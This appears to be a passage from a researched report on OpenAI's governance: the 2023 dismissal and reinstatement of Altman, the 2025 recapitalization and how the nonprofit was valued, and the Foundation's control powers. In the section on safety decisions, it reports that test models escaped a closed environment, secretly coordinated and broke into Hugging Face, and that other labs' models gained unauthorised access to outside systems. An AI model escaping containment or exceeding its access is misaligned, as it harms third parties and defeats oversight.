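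Employees also stood to lose a lot of money. OpenAI had been arranging for investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital to buy some of the staff's stakes at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. At that price, a 0.001% stake was worth $860,000, but it might have been worth nothing if the company fell apart. OpenAI paid the employees it could not replace largely in such stakes, while the independent directors held none.

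It is hard to tell how much the sale mattered. In their letter, the employees attacked the board's competence and did not mention the sale. Many of those who signed were probably loyal to Altman, or did not want to be left behind by their colleagues. Sutskever had a large stake, worth about $7 billion by May 2026 according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but he testified that he had not worried about losing it. He said he signed to try to save the company from destruction.

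Microsoft could offer the staff jobs, computers and the models all at once. OpenAI might have managed any one of these pressures alone, since a developer can survive some resignations, and a cloud supplier that cannot do the research itself has reason to be patient. In Hart and colleagues' model, employees have more bargaining power when the owner cannot carry out their ideas without them, and OpenAI in November 2023 was close to the extreme case of that dependence.

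### The review and the testimony

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors' public statement had described their reasons accurately and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. They had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters the review had concluded that the old board acted in good faith.

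OpenAI never published the full report. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, although Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit produced much more detail. All the main witnesses agreed that some of OpenAI's leaders had stopped trusting Altman. They disagreed about whether he had lied, what part safety played, and what Microsoft did.

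Toner testified by video that the directors had acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and said the board doubted it could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. Altman said there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

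WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Toner, however, testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Local News Matters (2026). Both accounts can be true if the directors' complaint was about Altman's honesty, including his honesty about safety. The episode did not directly test whether the nonprofit's board could stop the company from releasing a dangerous and profitable model, because the board was not trying to do that.

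The closest thing to a safety dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that November. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Toner said the model came out without that review and that Altman told the directors it did not need one. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the review, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Sutskever's memo covered what appears to be the same episode, but he admitted under questioning that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

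Nadella denied pressing the board to restore Altman, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, and said he had repeatedly asked directors what had happened without getting a real explanation. Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reported that he acknowledged helping Altman return. The two accounts may differ mostly in wording, since Nadella had little need to press the directors himself once Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI.

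### Three readings

Toner and McCauley concluded that the structure had failed, and argued in The Economist in May 2024 that a company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The best evidence for this view is that the board used its most important power, dismissing the chief executive, for a reason the structure was meant to cover, and had to reverse the decision within days. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, said that choosing and assessing the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties. He said a board should not accept unreliable information from the chief executive and may dismiss him if he is not advancing the mission.

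Others blame the directors. Nadella called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city", and WilmerHale's findings on the process support this criticism. Sutskever agreed that it was rushed, which he attributed to the board being "inexperienced" in such matters. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors had no permanent successor ready, and gave staff and partners no account of events as convincing as Altman's. A board that had lined up a successor, spoken to Microsoft and published a few checked examples might have kept more of the staff.

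The directors had a reason for secrecy, since Altman would probably have learned of a wider inquiry before they could act. More openness also might not have been enough. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots, so she knew the allegations as well as anyone. She still wanted Altman to remain chief executive and thought the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had written the memo, and he changed sides in three days. Better preparation would probably have helped with the hundreds of employees who knew nothing, but the danger to the company swayed the two executives who knew most.

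OpenAI's case shows that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive is not always enough to make a dismissal last. One case cannot show how often that power would fail, and the pressures on the board all arrived within four days, so it is unclear which was decisive. OpenAI was also unusual in having a very popular chief executive and an investor able to hire the entire staff. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose company funds its own operations, forced out seven directors in 2025, and its decision stood. Ordinary boards can also face staff revolts, but they usually have the support of the investors who elected them.

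The third reading is that the structure worked in law and the fight changed who sat on the board. No court overturned the dismissal, and no investor gained a vote. The departing directors negotiated their own replacement, reportedly insisting on an investigation and on keeping Altman and Brockman off the new board at first. The nonprofit still controlled the company, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat in 2024. The new board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

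How the nonprofit would use its control depended on its directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new board members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 alongside three new directors with backgrounds in business, law and philanthropy. OpenAI later adopted a rule that two-thirds of the directors must agree before the board can dismiss the chief executive, a threshold that four votes out of six would have met exactly.

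## OpenAI's conversion and its price, 2024 to 2025

In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI, which lost about $5 billion that year, at a valuation of $157 billion. That money would become debt if the company did not restructure within two years, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. By May 2025, investors could have demanded $26.6 billion back, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely. The nonprofit's directors could still refuse to restructure, but it had become very expensive to do so.

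### From the December plan to the October closing

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The new company would run the business on its own, while the nonprofit would own some of the shares and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors putting in such large sums needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that its board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, a restriction the 2019 structure was meant to impose.

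Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned of "red flags" and feared that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the company would leave it free to become a normal business, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit's stake might be worth about $30 billion.

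A month later, Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. His lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI dropped its for-profit plan, and Altman suggested that Musk was only trying to slow down a competitor, Bloomberg reported. Even if the bid was insincere, a charity would struggle to defend accepting $30 billion for that control after a rival had publicly offered three times as much.

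Two groups of opponents wrote to California's attorney general in April 2025. Fortune reported that one, a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour groups, focused on getting fair market value for the charity's assets. The other group's letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), also went to Delaware's attorney general and argued that no price could make up for losing control. Its signatories included former OpenAI staff, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and scholars of corporate law and governance such as Lucian Bebchuk and Oliver Hart.

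Their letter compared the plan to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They also disputed OpenAI's argument about competition, writing that if OpenAI was a better builder of AGI than its rivals, the main reason was its legal duty to humanity, which the plan would remove. If investors only disliked the unfamiliar profit caps, they wrote, OpenAI could simplify its shares without ending the nonprofit's control.

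On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, crediting talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman told staff that the new plan was "not a sale". Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers sent the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They called Musk's bid a sham and argued that it was irrelevant because control was not changing hands. Keeping the nonprofit in control met the opponents' biggest demand, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to pay the nonprofit less.

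Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that control was of little use unless the new company's directors had to put the mission first. By default, they would only have to balance it against shareholders' returns. The campaign asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI write the duty to put the mission first into the company's certificate of incorporation. It also asked them to require that the duty be enforced either by the nonprofit, which would need enough power to do so, including the power to dismiss directors and executives, or by another system of oversight at least as independent and strong as the attorneys general's own.

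The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and current and former staff and other investors received 47%. The deal also needed Microsoft's consent. Under the terms they negotiated, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any human-level AI.

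### Which demands OpenAI met

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared the old structure, the December plan and the result. The table gives its main findings.

| Issue | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit control | Full control of management | No | Appoints directors; can block unsafe releases |
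| Mostly independent board | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to help a careful rival that is close to AGI | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
| Nonprofit's economic rights | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

The campaign called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. It gained mainly on control, but lost on the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. OpenAI's account is more favourable but does not contradict these facts. Its chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit remained in control, that talks with the attorneys general had led to several changes, and that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against AI risks.

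Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the result with. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared it to being mugged by someone who demands all your money and settles for half. He objected to the price but was fairly happy with the terms on control, which he thought could matter more than the money if they lasted.

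### What the nonprofit gave up

OpenAI's lawyers described the nonprofit's assets as mainly two economic interests, a capped stake in the company and a residual stake in any profit left after everyone had reached their cap. Critics count control of the company as a third asset, which OpenAI said the nonprofit was keeping. Each of the three needs a different valuation method.

The capped stake is the smallest of the three interests and the easiest to value. OpenAI never published its size, but Reuters reported in 2023 that it was about 2%. At the closing price, the company was worth $500 billion, so an ordinary 2% stake would have been worth $10 billion. On that basis, nearly all of the Foundation's $130 billion was payment for the other two interests.

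Buyers normally pay more per share for a stake that lets them choose a company's managers and strategy. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, put this control premium at $30 billion or more just before the October 2024 funding round, according to The Markup (2025). The $30 billion figure was about 19% of OpenAI's value at the time. Mowshowitz's range, as Obsolete reported it, was 20% to 40% of the company, or $100 billion to $200 billion at the closing price.

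OpenAI argued that a charity that sells no control is owed no premium. But the nonprofit did give up some control. Before the closing, it managed the business through an entity it owned. Afterwards, it appointed the directors of a company that must weigh shareholders' returns in every decision except those about safety and security. It should therefore have received some of the premium, but there is no standard way to calculate how much.

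The residual stake is the hardest to value and probably the largest. It works like a stock option, paying nothing until total payouts reach the caps and then receiving all payouts beyond them. The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated that the caps added up to about $272 billion, close to the figure OpenAI's representative gave under oath.

The caps could also grow. If OpenAI had paid Microsoft nothing for 15 years, the 20% yearly increase would have raised Microsoft's largest cap from $60 billion to $924 billion. If Levine's total includes Microsoft's original $92 billion, all the caps would then have totaled about $1.14 trillion.

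The table compares the old residual stake with the new 26%, leaving out the warrant, later share sales and the old 2%.

| Total OpenAI eventually pays out | Old claim, caps of $272 billion | Old claim, caps of $1.14 trillion | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
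| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit is better off under the new deal only if OpenAI pays out less than about $370 billion in total with the lower caps, or less than about $1.5 trillion with the higher caps. The higher caps are an extreme case, because any payment to Microsoft would have slowed their growth.

### Was 26% fair?

Mowshowitz thought a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, Transformer reported. Defenders of the deal can reply that the nonprofit's old claim on profits was shrinking and would have paid out only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history.

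The nonprofit's claim was indeed shrinking, because Microsoft's cap rose each year and new investment put more claims ahead of it. If the $26.6 billion that investors could demand back had come with a cap of six times the investment, as Microsoft's later money did, it would have put another $160 billion of claims ahead of the nonprofit. Mowshowitz accepts that any estimate must account for investment since Levine made his estimate. The nonprofit would also be paid last, and money received in 2045 is worth much less than money today.

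The point about extreme valuations is weaker than it sounds, because a company's price already reflects its chance of extreme success. If OpenAI was worth $500 billion because it was certain to pay out that much, then with caps of $272 billion the nonprofit's residual stake would be worth $228 billion, or 46% of the company. If it was worth $500 billion because it had a one-in-ten chance of paying out $5 trillion and would otherwise pay nothing, the stake would be worth about $470 billion, or 95%. In that second case, the stake would still be worth about $390 billion, or 77%, with caps of $1.14 trillion.

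The more OpenAI's price depended on a small chance of enormous profits, the more of the company belonged to the nonprofit. A business that was losing billions a year and was still valued at $500 billion was presumably closer to the second example than the first. Lovely makes the related point that investors had little reason to fight to remove caps they never expected to reach.

He also cites a calculation, based on the economist Anton Korinek's models of AGI, in which OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion and Microsoft would get less than 1% of the total under the old terms. Mowshowitz, who agrees with him about the deal, calls that calculation "deeply silly", but the argument for a larger stake doesn't depend on it.

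Microsoft's stake before and after the deal provides a more solid check. After one 20% increase in its cap, Microsoft could have received at most about $104 billion. Its new stake was worth $135 billion at closing, and its returns were no longer capped. The comparison is imperfect, because the cap would have kept rising and OpenAI might never have paid it in full, but it suggests that lifting the caps transferred a good deal of value to existing investors.

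Some of the critics' numbers are too high, though. Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss above $250 billion and thought a case could be made for more than $500 billion. At the closing price, a loss of $250 billion would mean the nonprofit had been entitled to 76% of OpenAI, and a loss of $500 billion would mean it had been entitled to more than the whole company. He at first believed the $500 billion valuation left out the nonprofit's share, but later corrected this. His figures make more sense for a company worth $1 trillion, the value he expected at a stock market listing. At that value, the table shows a gap of $468 billion between the nonprofit's old claim, with the lower caps, and its new stake.

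A stake above 50% therefore looks defensible, but only if investors had the lower caps or OpenAI's price rested mainly on a chance of extreme success. The exact cap on each investor and the financial forecasts that OpenAI showed them would help settle the question, but they are not public.

### Whether the caps had to go

OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had insisted on changes. The conditions attached to the money support this, at least for new investors. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago and a signatory of the April letter, replied that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits fundraising. But that was the cap for the first investors. Someone buying in at a $157 billion valuation could not hope for anything like a hundredfold return, and would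 care more about how many others would be paid before them.

Mowshowitz makes a stronger objection, that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the old caps for Microsoft and the early backers, who had already invested. But Microsoft could block the restructuring, so OpenAI had to offer it something. That explains why the caps were removed, but it doesn't show that the nonprofit got a fair price for giving them up.

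The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among the attorney general's three aims. Her office had reviewed the deal for a year and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it, but her announcement included no valuation. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's statement that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), experts and advocates said the details could revive worries about misuse of charitable tax exemptions.

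In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk asked for up to $134 billion to go back to the nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Musk told the jury the OpenAI case is simple*. The jury never had to decide what the nonprofit was owed, because Musk had sued too late.

### The warrant

The Foundation's warrant partly replaces its claim to profits above the caps. According to OpenAI, the warrant's payout depends on the share price when it expires after 15 years, in 2040. The Foundation gets shares only if the price has risen more than tenfold by then, and it gets more shares the higher the price goes.

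The share price would have to grow about 17% a year to rise tenfold in 15 years. That would make OpenAI worth at least $5 trillion, and more if it issues new shares in the meantime, because the test applies to the price of each share. Under the old claim, the nonprofit would have received every dollar after total payouts passed roughly $272 billion. The warrant starts to pay at a company value about 18 times that amount, and gives the nonprofit only part of the gain.

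The size of that part is unknown because OpenAI has not published the number of shares. Obsolete relayed a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company's value reached $5 trillion. That is less than the gap between the old claim and the new stake at that value, which is between $2.6 trillion and $3.4 trillion.

The trigger is less remote than it looked in 2025. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI raised money in early November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The share price has roughly doubled since the closing, after allowing for the new shares sold in 2026, and 14 years remain.

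Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed when the public might need caution. The Foundation would gain most from a gamble that could take the share price far past the trigger, even if it could also ruin the company. Its old claim created a similar incentive, since it too paid only if OpenAI made enormous profits. The ordinary 26% stake slightly offsets this incentive, because it would lose its value if the company failed.

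## How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through special Class N shares, not through its 26% stake. Those shares let it choose the directors and veto certain changes to the company. It also has a committee that can block the release of a model.

Most of these powers appear in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General on 27 October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained similar commitments. Some of the powers are put into effect by a contract between the Foundation and the company, which OpenAI has not published.

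### Class N shares

As long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Not For Private Gain, the campaign that opposed the conversion, pointed out in November 2025 that the certificate also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. They may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

The company also needs the Foundation's written consent before it can:

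- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its certificate that contains its mission;
- agree to a merger or sale that would in effect cash out the shareholders, or sell a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that carry a vote on electing directors, with an exception for Class B shares;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder more than others.

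Under the exception, the company can issue Class B shares to pay for an acquisition without asking the Foundation. Class B shareholders can presumably vote on removing directors, so a large acquisition could add shareholders who can help remove the Foundation's appointees.

The Foundation can use the list to veto changes to the company's structure, but not ordinary business decisions such as a budget, a price, a data centre contract or a sale of new shares that carry no vote in electing directors. If it disliked such a decision, its remedy would be to replace the directors who made it.

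### What happens as the stake shrinks

The March 2026 funding round probably cut the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22% but left its value at about $190 billion. The $852 billion valuation included the new money, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*, so a 26% stake in a company worth $730 billion became a 22.3% stake in one worth $852 billion.

This is an estimate, since OpenAI's own account of its structure gave only the October 2025 figure in mid-2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the stake at close to $200 billion in a September review of how OpenAI had kept its promises, which is consistent with the estimate.

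The Foundation's stake is likely to be diluted further. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had cut the target from at least $1.4 trillion after investors showed less interest than it expected. If the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, the round would reduce the Foundation's stake to about 21.9%.

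The memorandum sets no minimum for the Foundation's holding of ordinary shares, so the Foundation could in principle own 1% of OpenAI and still appoint every director. Carlsberg's foundation, by contrast, must keep more than a quarter of the brewer's capital.

Dilution weakens the Foundation's power to protect its directors from removal. The following figures assume that each ordinary share has one vote and every shareholder votes. When the Foundation held 26%, the owners of 90% of the other shares had to agree to remove a director. At 22.3% the figure is 86%, and at 10% it would be 74%. Microsoft's 27% would have fallen to about 23% with the same dilution, so Microsoft and the Foundation together could still block any removal.

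### Decisions about safety

Delaware law lets a company's certificate of incorporation change what its directors may consider. Under OpenAI's certificate, directors deciding safety and security issues may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance different interests does not apply to those issues.

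Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion in three months, and three more months of testing would probably find nothing wrong. An ordinary PBC board could decide that the delay would cost too much. OpenAI's board is not allowed to consider the $5 billion, but it could still release the model immediately if it believed that the public would benefit more from early access than from more testing, or that a less careful rival would take the lead during the delay. A director who believes that whatever benefits OpenAI benefits humanity could make the same decision with or without the clause.

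It is also unclear which decisions the clause covers. It clearly covers the release of a model, but it may or may not cover the budget for safety testing, the deadline for a product or a contract with the military. OpenAI has not said publicly how it decides what is covered. Not For Private Gain regretted that the clause does not explicitly extend to other areas where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

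The Foundation controls OpenAI mainly through its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same papers as its directors. The committee has what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

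Kolter testified in May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had held up others by asking for more data. He said nobody had resisted, which might mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very expensive. The public does not know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

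The hardest test of the Foundation's control so far involved unreleased models. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's review, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

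Not For Private Gain lists the mission-only clause as "potentially noncompliant" because of this and other incidents. The evidence for that is weak, because bad containment does not show that directors put money first, and models from Anthropic and Meta, which have different owners and boards, also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incident is more relevant to the committee's authority, which extends to how OpenAI develops models. The committee could therefore have demanded tighter controls on the tests in June, but only if someone had told it about the problem. OpenAI has not said whether anyone did, but it has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

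The committee's judgement matters more because OpenAI's written rules have gaps. Where the rules don't cover a model, the Foundation's check on its release is the committee's decision. OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025. As of September 2026, it had no safeguards for models at the highest risk level, though OpenAI had put a new model, Astra, at that level for its hacking ability. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing and promised to update the framework.

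### Three disputes

The committee could stop a model without the agreement of the company's board, chief executive or investors. The company could argue that the decision was not really about safety, withhold information the committee needed, or release the model anyway. If it released the model, the Foundation would have to enforce its contract against a company whose directors are nearly all the Foundation's own. The Foundation's board might also give in and narrow the committee's powers, although it would have to tell California's attorney general in advance. Staff and investors could apply the kind of pressure that brought Altman back in 2023, which no clause in a certificate prevents.

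Shareholders would find it much harder to replace the board. With two-thirds of the votes, they could remove a third of the directors, or three of the current nine, and another three a year later, but the Foundation would choose all the replacements. They could not avoid this by selling the company or giving themselves a vote on appointments, because both need the Foundation's consent. They could still remove particular directors, such as one who had voted to halt a profitable model. Investors have more power through funding than through voting, since they can decline to provide the money for OpenAI's next data centre.

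The Foundation could sell its ordinary shares and keep control. The memorandum does not prevent a sale, and some critics would welcome one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 nonprofits, planned to press the Foundation to diversify its investments in case AI valuations collapsed. The main obstacle is finding buyers, because OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange.

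The Foundation's board alone decides whether to give up the Class N shares. If it did, the Foundation would lose its right to appoint directors and all its consent rights. The company could then amend the article that contains its mission and the mission-only clause without asking the Foundation. The Foundation's directors have a fiduciary duty to the mission, so they would have to explain how the sale served it. They must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a cut in the Class N rights. The attorney general could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the deal, and perhaps go to court, but the memorandum does not provide a veto. The Zeiss foundation's statutes give much stronger protection because they rule out a sale altogether.

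### One group of directors, two boards

How well the Foundation's powers work depends on the people who use them. In September 2026 its board had ten members, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

OpenAI chose to have the two boards share directors. It says that shared directors help the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success advance together, and "avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. Directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is building, which part-time outsiders might not, and two boards with different members could contradict each other in an emergency. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, has argued that the Foundation's and the company's interests match anyway, because a more successful company makes the Foundation's stake more valuable and so gives it more to spend on charity.

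Taylor's argument covers only the Foundation's wealth. The Foundation also has to be able to say no to the company, and the value of its shares doesn't help with that. In the Danish studies, companies did best when one or two people sat on both boards, so the evidence supports some overlap, but far less than nine directors out of ten. The Chronicle of Philanthropy contrasts OpenAI with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which it describes as having a fully independent board, but the contrast is weaker since that foundation's chair also became Novo Nordisk's chair in 2025.

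The idea of giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI shows how the interests of the Foundation and the company's other shareholders can diverge. OpenAI has not said whose shares it would hand over. At the March valuation, 5% was worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, every owner would bear the cost in proportion, and the Foundation would lose about $9.5 billion. If the Foundation handed over its own shares, it would lose the whole $43 billion and the other shareholders would lose nothing. Directors acting for the company's shareholders might well prefer the second method, and the Foundation's directors should resist it, but nine people serve on both boards.

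Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The company's own compliance chief helps to provide it.

The attorneys general also required OpenAI to have a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board within a year of the recapitalization. By early September OpenAI had not named one. In July it had added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, but both joined both boards. OpenAI does not seem to have announced a second Foundation-only director by the deadline, 28 October 2026. That is weak evidence that it missed the deadline, because an existing director could have left the company's board with little publicity.

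Most of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no interests that might compromise their judgement. Altman is the only employee on the board, so OpenAI easily meets the first condition. The board itself decides which directors meet the second. Nubank and BNY are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, and Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have business links of this kind.

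Directors' own shares could matter even more. An unlisted company does not have to publish what its directors own, so outsiders know little about how much each director would lose if the committee halted a model. Directors of Danish foundations, for comparison, get a modest fee and no stock options.

#### The committee's staff

The committee's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them. Taylor confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had no staff working on AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

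The Foundation could quickly get the committee more support. The company must provide the Foundation with staff, research and access to models free of charge where it reasonably needs them, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. So the committee's lack of support is probably a choice. A few full-time experts reporting to Kolter rather than Altman would have had a better chance of hearing about the test environment in June.

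Not For Private Gain also offers a less flattering explanation of the Class N shares. If most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint the board protects those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft and does little for the public. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defence against Musk's takeover bid. On this view, the shares protect the directors much as Zuckerberg's extra votes protect him at Meta. The delays that Kolter described count against the strongest form of this view, since a board that cared only about its own position would have had no reason to allow them.

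### Dismissing the chief executive

The rule for removing Altman also changed in October 2025, from a simple majority of the nonprofit's board to two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, described the change in his trial report, and *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026) summarised it as making Altman harder to fire.

The effect is smaller than it sounds, because Altman no longer counts as a voter. The table compares the two rules, assuming nobody has left either board.

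| | Votes needed under the old rule | Other directors Altman needed | Votes needed under the new rule | Other directors Altman needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5 of the Foundation's 8 directors | 3 | 4 of the company's 6 non-employees | 3 |
| From July 2026 | 6 of the Foundation's 10 directors | 4 | 6 of the company's 8 non-employees | 3 |

The new rule did not change the number of allies Altman needed on the October 2025 board, but it began to help him when the board grew. Drecksler reports Schizer as saying that two allies would be enough. For the smaller board, that would be right only if the rule requires more than two-thirds, because four out of six is exactly two-thirds.

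The new rule would not have saved Altman in 2023 either, because all three non-employee directors at the time voted to dismiss him.

The Foundation also has a way around the rule. If five of the eight non-employee directors wanted a new chief executive and three did not, the vote would fail. But those five and Kolter would make up six of the Foundation's ten directors. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, they could remove the three dissenters from the company's board and vote again, five to none. The fight would be very public, and the events of 2023 suggest that the staff and Microsoft would influence the outcome more than the vote count would.

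### The Foundation's money

At the end of 2025, the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was in shares and $26.8 billion was in rights to further shares, essentially the warrant. These holdings make the Foundation the richest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

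If the $140.2 billion was still a 26% stake, the whole company was worth about $539 billion, and the shares and warrant together were worth 31% of that. That is well short of the majority stake that some critics of the recapitalization wanted.

The Foundation has given away very little of this wealth. Its spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when the staff moved to the new partnership, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. The 2025 grants came to roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its assets, and nearly all of the money went to 208 community nonprofits. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, a Californian grant maker, called it "an embarrassingly small amount".

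The Foundation committed $25 billion in October 2025 without setting a timetable, but in March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. It also began to hire, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of medical research, took charge of life sciences, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, took charge of AI risks. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

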